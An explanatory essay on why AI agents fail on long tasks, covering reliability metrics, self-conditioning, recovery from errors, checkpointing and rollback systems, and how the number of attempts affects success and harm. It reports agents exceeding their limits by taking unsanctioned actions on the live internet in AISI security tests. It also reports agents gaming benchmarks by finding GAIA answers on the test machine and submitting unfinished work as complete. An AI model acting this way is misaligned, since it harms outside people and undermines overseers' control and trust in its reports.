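A customer asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for a family funeral, and it wrongly told him that he could claim the discount after travelling. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. The airline had argued that he should have checked the answer elsewhere, but the tribunal held it responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies. The chatbot might have answered correctly if asked again, but the customer had no reason to ask again.

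Rabanser and colleagues argue that an accuracy score leaves out much of what makes an agent dependable. They borrow four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divide them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it covers | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Outcomes, actions taken and resources used |
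| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failures | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is informative | Agreement between stated confidence and results |
| Safety | Whether failures do harm | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, using files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline part of τ-bench, cut from 50 tasks to 26 because the rest contained errors. Each agent did every task five times, with randomness set as low as its model allowed. They also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and asked the agents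 to rate their confidence after finishing. Another model judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, while overall reliability, the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only a little. τ-bench showed moderate gains and GAIA hardly any. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the team's results, adds that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Three of its agents show the overall pattern:

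| | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable agent | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Most accurate agent | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Least accurate agent | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

These figures include two corrections to the first version of the study. The original formula for outcome consistency scored a task zero unless all five runs had the same outcome. The new formula is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, so a task with four successes in five scores 0.36. The team also found that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or in copies on the web, and it blocked the routes it had found.

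The comparison between accuracy and overall reliability is less striking than it looks, because some scores had less room to improve than others. Robustness was already 0.92 for the least accurate agent and could hardly rise further. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so weak agents can score well on consistency too. Most of the difference between the top and bottom of the table comes from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. The team measures predictability with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

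The separate measures are more informative, especially discrimination, which is the chance that an agent gave a higher confidence rating to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, so its confidence was almost useless for deciding which results to check or which tasks to repeat. An agent that assigned 80% confidence to everything would have had a slightly better predictability score. The most reliable agent scored 0.75 on discrimination. For someone who must choose among results without a good checker, that could easily make up for five points less accuracy.

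Agents also differ in how often they break rules, even when their accuracy is nearly the same. The judge found violations in about 1% of the most accurate agent's tasks and about 6% of those of another agent with 79.0% accuracy. Repeated attempts raise this risk. If violations are independent, the chance of at least one in eight attempts is about 8% for the first agent and 39% for the second. Picking the best result with a checker does not undo a wrong refund issued in a discarded run. Rabanser and colleagues found that most violations were of low or moderate severity, but they report safety separately from overall reliability because an average can hide a rare disaster.

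One objection to this approach is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept that this is true of an agent that never fails, but at any lower accuracy an agent can still be either steady or erratic. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

However, consistency is not always desirable, and the two views favor different behavior from an agent. Rabanser and colleagues note that variety is useful in brainstorming. It is also useful when searching for a proof with a good checker, since identical attempts would be wasted. But an airline handling refunds needs the same correct decision every time. Whether a person reviews the work also matters. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant,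 but Rabanser and colleagues would not let it act alone.

Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about long tasks. They used two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and they note that episodes in existing benchmarks last minutes. They leave the study of how errors build up over hours or days to future work.

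## Whether models recover from mistakes within a run

Programmers make mistakes all day and still finish their projects, because they notice a broken build and fix it. An agent that could do the same would not need a flawless run to finish the 500-step task, which looked hopeless when a single wrong step ruined it. Whether an agent can recover depends on how much damage a mistake does to the task and how well the agent works after making one.

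### What a mistake costs

Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert's choices, worked out the mathematics of recovering from mistakes long before language-model agents existed. Suppose a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stays in the middle of the lane. If the car drifts towards the verge, it is in a situation its training never covered, and it may steer even worse.

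Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert encounters. If J is the expected total cost, then

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The square arises because the learner has up to T chances to make its first mistake, and may then incur the maximum loss on every remaining step. ε measures only how the learner behaves in situations the expert encounters, not how it behaves after a mistake, so the bound has to allow for the worst case, in which the learner never recovers.

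Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) addressed this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert states the right choice in every situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the examples so far. After roughly uT rounds, at least one version of the learner satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

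Here ε is the lowest error rate that any available version could achieve on the situations the learners reached themselves. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over right afterwards. If u stays small however long the task is, the total loss grows only in proportion to the task's length, T. If even the expert can't repair a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the total loss can again grow with the square of T.

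With an error rate of one in 10,000, lengthening a task from 100 to 1,000 steps raises the first bound on extra loss a hundredfold, from 1 to 100. With u = 5, the second bound rises tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, excluding the constant.

Neither bound applies directly to language models, which learn from a mixture of human text and reinforcement learning on their own attempts. The bounds also sum the loss at each step, while many long tasks are only graded pass or fail at the end. But they separate two conditions for recovery. Mistakes in the task must be easy to repair, and the agent must have learned to act well in the situations its own mistakes create.

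### When errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test the second condition. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The prompt supplied the numbers and the order in which to add them, so the model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan.

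They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong. One early mistake therefore did not make every later answer count as wrong, and a fall in accuracy meant that the model was making new mistakes.

The first tests used open Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy would take 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of numbers almost perfectly over long runs, so the hard part was keeping a running total while doing both.

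The longer context and the model's own mistakes could each have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With a completely correct history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, which shows the effect of length. As they increased the share of wrong answers, accuracy fell further. This is good evidence for self-conditioning, because the researchers controlled the errors in the history.

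Larger models handled length better, but not errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect on turn 100 if the history was correct, but they still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of a model's training is predicting likely text, and a page of wrong sums is likely to be followed by another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, which helps when a prompt contains good examples but hurts when it contains their own errors.

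Developers train thinking models with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all of them were. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not make them similarly resistant to earlier errors. Reinforcement learning may have made the thinking models aim for correct answers rather than likely text. The setup also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models worked on each turn afresh and did not refer back to old answers in their reasoning.

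A model can safely ignore its old answers on this task because all the words are still in the context and it can add them up again. An agent that has overwritten a file or sent an email can't ignore what it did. The result shows that thinking can prevent self-conditioning, but not that thinking models can repair damage.

Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. When models had to answer immediately, even the largest could not reliably add more than about six numbers. With thinking, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. These models are from 2025, so the figures are probably out of date.

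Sinha and colleagues also tried several remedies. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but this works only if those turns contain everything the model needs. The short prompts in MAKER, the Towers of Hanoi system, give the same protection. Telling models to check their previous total helped Gemma3 at first, but the extra text filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The thinking versions of Qwen3 hardly benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

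On the addition task, taking a majority vote on each turn helped a Gemma3 model with 12 billion parameters only slightly. Using the same number of tokens for written reasoning helped much more.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents doing realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These estimates are loose, since an agent may repeat a mistake because the mistake is in its context or because it doesn't know any better.

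### Recovery in simulated businesses

On the addition task, the model got no feedback when it made a mistake. Agents often do get such feedback, and *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents respond to it, using 1,050 tasks built in seven simulated business settings, including finance, logistics and manufacturing. Each task consists of many local goals, such as publishing a page or making a booking, and later goals use the results of earlier ones. Five models attempted every task once: GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6, and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.8, DeepSeek V4.1 and Qwen3.8.

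The tasks come in five sizes, from 64K to 1M tokens. Size is the maximum number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a scripted solution, so it measures the amount of work rather than the length of the model's context. The program running the agent summarised the context whenever it reached about 200,000 tokens. On average, agents met 90.4% of the local goals in the smallest tasks and 46.8% in the largest.

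Liu and colleagues measured recovery from the first time a goal failed a check and the agent received feedback about it. They counted the goal as recovered within three checks if it passed at least one of its next three. They calculated the recovery rate for each run and then averaged across runs, so that a few runs with hundreds of failures would not dominate the result.

| Outcome for a failed goal | 64K tasks | 1M tasks |
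|---|---|---|
| Recovered within three further checks | 84.4% | 69.6% |
| Recovered within seven further checks | 87.9% | 73.0% |
| Not recovered, with fewer than seven checks | 10.4% | 24.7% |
| Not recovered after seven checks | 1.7% | 2.3% |

Recovery was about 15 percentage points lower on the largest tasks, and all five models showed a decline. Liu and colleagues took finished runs and counted how many goals had passed by the third check and by the seventh, without giving the agents any extra checks. Recovery was only about three and a half points higher by the seventh check. This doesn't show that retrying soon stops working, because in the largest tasks about nine in ten of the unrecovered goals never had seven checks, and about 10% of all failed goals never had another check at all. Usually the agents stopped trying or the run ended, so nobody knows how many of those goals they could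 have recovered.

Many agents stopped early. In the largest tasks, 54% of unsuccessful final answers came from agents that had met less than a quarter of their goals and still had more than half of their tool calls left, compared with 2.4% in the smallest tasks. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted its answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. The program prompted it to confirm, and it submitted again without doing more work.

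Runs that continued often recovered. Liu and colleagues looked at runs in which a goal had failed by the time the agent had used as many tool calls as the scripted solution. At that point, 13.6% of these runs had succeeded on the smallest tasks and 5.3% on the largest. By the end of the full allowance of tool calls, which was at most 50% larger, 70.8% and 27.4% had succeeded.

A run can still succeed after an early mistake, even if the run is very long. In one of the largest logistics tasks, Grok 4.6 completed all 256 bookings even though 170 of its 3,571 tool calls produced errors. In the largest tasks, runs with at least one failed goal had about 20 failed goals on average. If the agent had recovered each one independently at the average rate of 74%, which counts recoveries at any later check, a run with 20 failures would have fixed them all only about once in 400 attempts. The actual success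 rate was 27.4%, which suggests that some runs fixed nearly all their failures while others fixed few. Some of the difference may also arise because many runs had far fewer than 20 failures.

Recovery also made up for some forgetting. When a summary had removed an earlier result that the agent needed, the agent's work passed the first check 77.2% of the time, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in the context. Further checks raised the pass rates to 89.8% and 91.8%, closing most of the gap, but the agent needed about twice as many of these additional checks when the result had been removed.

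Agents may have recovered less often on large tasks because they became worse at repairing mistakes, or because the mistakes were harder to repair when more of the work depended on them. The program around the model also affects performance. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the standard setup and 84% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The two setups differed in several ways, including their tools and how they handled context, so it isn't clear which difference was responsible. But the gap is large enough that the recovery rates should be treated as results for particular agents, not as fixed properties of the models.

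*SkillHorizon*'s recovery rates cover only failures that the environment reported. They do not show how often an agent notices a mistake that produces no error message, which it must do before it can recover.

### Blocked routes and repeated calls

Recovering from a failure may take only a small correction, but sometimes an agent has to abandon its plan. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested the second case with 830 database questions and a library of 4,450 functions. When an agent tried a function that would have worked, the system could disable that function and tell the agent to try another. The agent had made no mistake, and the question was still solvable because every question had at least two solutions that used different functions.

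| Model | Accuracy without the block | Accuracy with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Each model lost between 36% and 45% of its accuracy. Larger models in the same family answered more questions but were no more resilient to the block. Much of the difficulty was in finding the second route, as the right function never appeared in the agent's search results in more than half of the failures. When Wang and colleagues instead gave Qwen 2.5 a list of three functions, including all those it needed, the block reduced its accuracy only slightly.

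Persistence was not always useful either. When the researchers removed every solution, Llama 3.3 often correctly gave up before using all its turns, while Qwen 2.5 tended to keep going. All these models are old and none is a thinking model, so the drop may not be the same size in current agents. But the experiment shows that an agent can receive a clear error message and still fail to recover.

An agent may also repeat a failed call. Most agent programs add the failed call and its error message to the context, on the assumption that the model will learn from them. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested this assumption on six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). After the context recorded that a call had failed, the average probability that the model would write that call again, among four candidate calls, rose from 6% to 54%.

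Gumaan tested whether the model was misunderstanding the error message or copying text from its context by replacing the message with a neutral note that did not indicate whether the call had succeeded. The failed call still became more likely, and this increase accounted for 83% of the total effect. A more detailed error message made almost no difference. Replacing the call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect. The cause resembles that of self-conditioning, since in both cases the model continues a pattern that its own mistake put in the context.

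Gumaan then let one model with half a billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks, always choosing its most likely output.

| Treatment of a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it in the context | 42% | 31% |
| Keep it and say "do not repeat" | 58% | 24% |
| Replace it with a description | 33% | 16% |
| Keep it but block the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |
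| Delete it | 33% | 80% |

Repeated mistakes were most common when the failed call was deleted. Deleting it restored the context that had produced the mistake, and a model that always chooses its most likely output will usually make the same mistake again in the same context. Random sampling would give it a chance to do something else. Simple retrying therefore fails unless the context or the output varies.

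Blocking repeats did not help the model solve more tasks, since the model had other problems, such as writing prose where the system expected a call. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the success rate, but its effect on repetition was too uncertain to explain the improvement. The table covers only one tiny model and 24 tasks, so it is weak evidence about the agents people use for long tasks. In Gumaan's main experiment, the larger models within each family copied less, but he warns against extending that trend to models many times their size.

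### Five explanations for failure on long tasks

Self-conditioning is one of five main possible explanations for why models do worse on long tasks, and they have different implications for retrying.

| Explanation | Why it affects long tasks more | Whether a new attempt would help |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Long tasks have vaguer goals and require more design choices | Only if the model sometimes chooses well and the checker can tell |
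| Specialised knowledge | Long tasks more often need skills that are hard to look up | Rarely, because the model has the same gaps each time |
| Random errors | More steps give more chances to fail | Yes, if a checker can identify a successful run |
| Unfamiliar territory and self-conditioning | Runs become longer than those in training, and mistakes build up in the context | Partly, because a fresh context removes old mistakes but the new run becomes just as long |
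| Poor management of time and effort | Long tasks require the agent to set priorities and abandon bad approaches | Sometimes, if the next attempt happens to take a better approach |

Repeated attempts help most when errors are random, but random errors can't fully explain why models fail on long tasks, because the same small risk at every step would not produce the falling hazard rate in METR's data. A simple version of this explanation also doesn't explain why a model's time horizons differ so much between fields.

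Specialised knowledge is probably a minor factor on METR's tasks, which are mostly in areas where models' knowledge is strong, such as software and machine learning. It may matter much more in ordinary jobs. Lack of judgement is harder to test, because the tasks that require the most judgement are the hardest to score automatically.

The results from *SkillHorizon* fit the last explanation particularly well. An agent that stops with 90% of its tool calls left could have kept working. It may need a program that checks its completed work against the list of goals and prompts it to continue, which would take less work than starting again. In Liu and colleagues' example, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed an unfinished answer, which suggests that a neutral prompt to confirm may not be enough.

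Several of these weaknesses may share a cause. Developers probably train models on many more short tasks than long ones, because short tasks are easier to create and cheaper to run. If so, training on longer tasks could reduce several of them at once, including agents' poor handling of their own mistakes, whereas repeated attempts with the same model would not.

### Testing recovery with planted mistakes

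Recovery rates from ordinary runs can't show how much harm a mistake does, because agents make more mistakes on tasks they already found difficult. Researchers could test this better by planting the mistake themselves. They could stop an agent halfway through a long task and make four copies of the run that differ only in where the mistake appears.

| | Correct work so far | Work contains a mistake |
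|---|---|---|
| **Mistake absent from the context** | Normal run | Tests damage to the work |
| **Mistake present in the context** | Tests self-conditioning | Ordinary mistake |

They would let each copy continue many times and compare how often it finished and at what cost. They would also need to vary the task's length, where they planted the mistake, and whether the agent received an error message.

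If runs with an ordinary mistake finished almost as often as normal runs, and the extra effort stayed about the same however much of the task remained, early mistakes would be easy to repair. This would correspond to a small u in the DAgger bound, except that the agent rather than an expert would make the repair. If the gap between the two kinds of run widened as the remaining work grew, long runs would have to avoid mistakes. The two intermediate copies would show how to address the gap. If the harm came mostly from the context, a fresh context with the same files would be enough, but if it came from the work itself, the agent would have to repair the files or go back to an earlier version.

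## Whether a failed attempt can be undone, and what restarting costs

An agent can return to an earlier version only if someone saved it, and returning helps only if the mistake changed nothing else. Repeated attempts likewise require that each failure leave the starting state intact or that someone restore it.

### What resets and what does not

Some work can be reset completely. A developer can discard a failed Lean proof, or delete a container (an isolated environment for running programs) along with all the code in it. The next attempt starts from an identical copy of the original state, so the failure wastes only time and money.

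Undoing other work can cost money. If an agent rents a cloud server and then fails a later check, restoring its files does not end the rental. Someone has to send the provider a second request to shut the server down. This request is a compensating action, which offsets the first action without erasing it. There may still be a bill or a cancellation fee.

Some actions cannot be undone. Once people have read a message or installed a published package, the sender or publisher can only issue a correction. Deleted data are lost permanently if nobody kept a copy, but with a backup the deletion may only cause a delay. Whether an action can be undone therefore depends partly on preparation.

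*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's context from the changes it has made to the outside world. A developer can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but whether the outside changes can be undone depends on what the agent did. The paper sorts actions into classes, from those that change nothing to those with no practical remedy. *POLAR* (2026), which describes a system for preventing risky tool calls, treats reversibility as a matter of degree and gives each action a score.

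### What 500 steps cost

Restarting can take a lot of extra work even when the failed attempt can be completely undone. In the earlier 500-step task, with 99% accuracy on each step, independent errors and no repairs, how much extra work it takes depends on when errors are discovered and how far back the agent has to go.

Suppose errors show only at the end, when a checker rejects the finished work. Every attempt then takes all 500 steps, and only 0.657% of attempts succeed, so the agent needs about 152 attempts on average (1/0.00657), or about 76,000 steps.

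If a checker catches each error immediately and the agent restarts from the beginning, it still needs about 152 attempts, but most of them end early. Every attempt reaches the first step, and it reaches the second with probability 0.99, the third with probability 0.99^2, and so on. The average attempt length is the sum of these probabilities, (1 − 0.99^500)/0.01, or 99.3 steps. The expected total is about 15,100 steps.

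If the agent saves its state after every correct step, it has to repeat only the step that failed. With a 99% chance of success per try, each step takes 1/0.99 tries on average, so a 500-step task takes 500/0.99, or about 505 tries.

| | 99% accuracy per step | 99.9% accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| Errors show only at the end | 76,000 steps | 825 steps |
| Restart at the first error | 15,100 steps | 649 steps |
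| Resume from the last good step | 505 steps | 501 steps |

At 99% accuracy, detecting errors early cuts the number of steps needed to a fifth, and saved states divide it by another 30. Extra attempts help far less, because 5,000 steps allow only ten complete attempts, which together have a 6% chance of producing a success. With the same 5,000 steps, an agent that resumes from the last good step will almost certainly finish with most of them unused. On a task like this, saved states can make up for a less reliable model, since this agent also needs fewer steps than a model with a tenth of its error rate that has no saved states and learns of its errors only at the end.

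The figure of 505 assumes that checking and saving are free. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) works out how often to check when each check has a fixed cost. Suppose that checking and saving together cost as much as c steps, and that the agent does this every k steps, repeating the whole stretch if it contains an error. The expected cost is

(500/k) × (k + c)/0.99^k

The best interval between checks is roughly the square root of c times the average number of steps between errors, which is 100 here. If c is 4, the agent should check about every 20 steps, and the total work is then equivalent to about 730 steps. The exact interval matters little, since any interval from 10 to 50 steps keeps the total below 900. *RippleCP* (2026) reports a similar result for real coding agents. It compared pairs of runs that continued from the same point, one with a new checkpoint (a saved state) and one without,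 and measured the resources each needed to recover from the same failure. Almost all the benefit came from having a checkpoint at all, and very little from choosing where to put it.

Late detection increases the number of steps an agent has to redo. An agent with 99% accuracy makes about five errors while completing 500 correct steps. If it notices each error 50 steps late, and can still identify the last good saved state, the total number of steps rises from 505 to roughly 750.

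Real agents may notice much later than that. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the origin of the fault in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs from their main collection, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through and took a median of another 67% of the run to show in the outcome. In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure, but the agents acted on it in only seven.

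They judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. The saved state would already contain that mistake, so they expected the restored agent to repeat it. These numbers are rough, because a language model classified the faults and nobody reran the agents. A restored agent might also happen to choose a better plan.

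### Systems that let agents go back

Saving an agent's state requires saving both its files and the memory of its running programs. If a developer restores only the files, a program may keep using information about files that no longer exist. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that restores a coding agent's files and memory together. In the paper's tests, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the memory, so DeltaBox saves only the changes. Saving takes about 11 milliseconds, while the agent is waiting for the model's reply, and restoring takes about two milliseconds. E2B, an existing system also tested in the paper, took about 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 seconds to restore.

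When agents searched through possible software repairs, DeltaBox reduced the share of time spent managing saved states from 39–51% to 1–2%. This makes frequent checkpoints practical, but DeltaBox can't undo changes outside the sandbox, such as a change to a remote database.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, measured whether returning to an earlier point helps agents finish more tasks. Their system saves the agent's context and working files at every call to the model. A stuck agent can choose one of these saved points and write a note about what went wrong. The system then restores the files and context from that point and adds the note. It can't undo network requests or restore the state of outside services.

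Zhuang and colleagues compared rewinding with continuing from the current state, and with restarting from the original files plus notes on earlier failures. They used two benchmarks: MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 tasks. On MettleBench, the agent learned after every failed submission which requirement it had failed first.

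| | Continue | Restart with notes | Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on MettleBench | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini on MettleBench | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

On Terminal-Bench, restarting did worse than continuing. One MettleBench task shows how a restart can hurt. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomy files and catalogue a collection without changing the six deliberately malformed files in it. The continuing agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files, and it could not recreate them exactly. The restarting agent got the original files back every time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in various ways over 26 restarts. The rewinding agent made the same mistake with the setting, but it went back to just before the mistake, kept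 the repairs and completed the task.

Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. When the system restored GPT-5.4's context but not the files, success on MettleBench was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% when the model continued without restoring anything. Without the notes, success was 51.2%.

Zhuang and colleagues compared rewinding with continuing from 50 failed end states. Rewinding led to success in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for continuing. The two approaches may not have used the same number of steps or tokens, because the researchers set no limit on either. Many runs stayed stuck even though the agents had an accurate checker to identify errors.

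*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method with the same limit on interaction for every approach. The model reviews its run from time to time and decides whether to go back and how far. The method restores simulated environments and, on GAIA, the agent's working files. Averaged over three benchmarks, its success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best alternative, depending on the model. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time with no recovery method, 70.5% with notes alone, 69.4% with rollback alone and 76.8% with both. The full method made about ten additional model calls per task.

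Rolling back does not always help. DeepSeek-V3 had an average success rate of 47.7% with GA-Rollback, an earlier method, and 62.9% with no recovery method. On ScienceWorld, GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with about once for Yu and colleagues' method. Frequent rollbacks may have used up steps that the agent needed to finish.

### Effects outside the sandbox

These systems mostly restore things that the developer controls. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that can reverse a coding agent's changes to local files but runs 14.5% slower. The paper points out that restoring files can't unsend a web request. To reverse outside actions, a system would need to know an opposite action for every request it allows. *POLAR* describes two systems that take a similar approach. SagaLLM prepares compensating actions when it sets up a job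 and carries them out in reverse order if the job fails. STRATUS keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate agent can undo them.

Few systems can undo their actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability it examined, and that rollback of effects outside the system was rarer still. This is partly because systems seldom record which information led to which actions, so when a piece of information turns out to be wrong, nobody knows what to undo.

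Restoring an agent to an earlier state can cause new damage. If it goes back to the moment before a payment, it has no memory of having paid and may pay again. Payment services often use a reference number to detect repeated requests, but the agent may give the new request a different number. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated services in *ACRFence*. In all ten runs with a restore, the agent repeated an action it had already completed, compared with none of the ten runs without one. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that an outside action would happen only once. They propose logging permanent actions and checking new requests against the log after a restore, but they have not yet tested this.

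### More attempts, more harm

Repeated attempts raise the chance of permanent harm as well as the chance of success. If each attempt has an independent probability h of doing permanent harm, the chance that this happens at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − h)^k, which is the formula for pass@k with harm in place of success.

The risk of harm is greatest when success is rare. Suppose each attempt at the 500-step task has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing harm, whether or not it succeeds. An agent that needs 152 attempts on average has a 13% chance of doing harm by the time it first succeeds. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 0.2% chance.

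In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models repeatedly attempted security challenges on simulated networks. The actions occurred in ten of these runs, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

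If the runs had been independent and alike, each would have had a 10/122, or 8.2%, chance of including such an action. The chance of at least one in ten runs would have been 1 − (112/122)^10, or about 57%.

But nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At each model's own rate, the chance of at least one in ten runs would be about 90% for Mythos 5 and 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though the second figure depends on a single run. The runs were also not independent. Each began in its own sandbox, but some agents found and used accounts and other material that earlier agents had left online, so those later runs did not have a fresh start.

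The 57% also does not apply to ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access without telling them to stay off the live internet, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that normally block dangerous activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe the challenge had no solution within its intended scope. AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing and can't yet say how likely it would be under other conditions.

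AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks lead models to try more inventive and less acceptable approaches, although some agents did this even when they had the instructions they needed. If AISI is right, the risk per attempt may be highest on the tasks that need the most attempts.

Developers can avoid much of this risk by delaying actions that can't be undone. Agents can make their attempts in a sandbox without outside access, and after a checker accepts a result, a person or program can publish or send it once. AISI now plans to allow internet access in its tests only where there is a specific reason. Delay is less practical in work such as customer service, where an agent often has to send a message before finding out what to do next.

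## Whether further attempts reach new answers

A sandbox makes retrying safe, but a new attempt is useful only if it can succeed where earlier ones failed. In Iyengar's data, the average success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct greatly overstated how often ten attempts would produce a solution, because the model almost never solved about a third of the 128 maths problems.

The model is old, but the arithmetic applies to any agent. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. As p rises from zero, this chance falls steeply at first and then levels off. Lowering p on some tasks therefore reduces coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once, by more than raising p by the same amount on others increases it. For a given average success rate, coverage is highest when every task is equally hard.

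### How coverage grows

Iyengar's data came from *Large Language Monkeys*, which drew 10,000 answers to each of the 128 problems. The table shows the share of problems with no correct answer.

| Attempts per problem | Unsolved, if all problems were equally hard | Unsolved, from the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 10 | 4% | 39% |
| 100 | practically none | 17% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1.6% |

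*Large Language Monkeys* found that coverage roughly followed a power law across many models and tasks, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by about the same number. The fit is only approximate. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, going from 10 to 100 attempts divides the unsolved share by 2.3, and each of the next two tenfold increases divides it by an average of 3.3.

A power law is surprising here. On any single problem, each additional attempt multiplies the chance of having failed so far by 1 − p, so this chance should fall exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. After k attempts, a model has almost certainly solved the problems with a success chance well above 1/k, and almost certainly not those with a chance well below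 it. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of problems with a success chance below about 1/k. If the share of problems with a chance below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, then for large k

share unsolved ≈ A × k^(−b)

where A is a constant. A small b means that many problems have a success chance close to zero. If success chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many problems unsolved. With b at 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the number.

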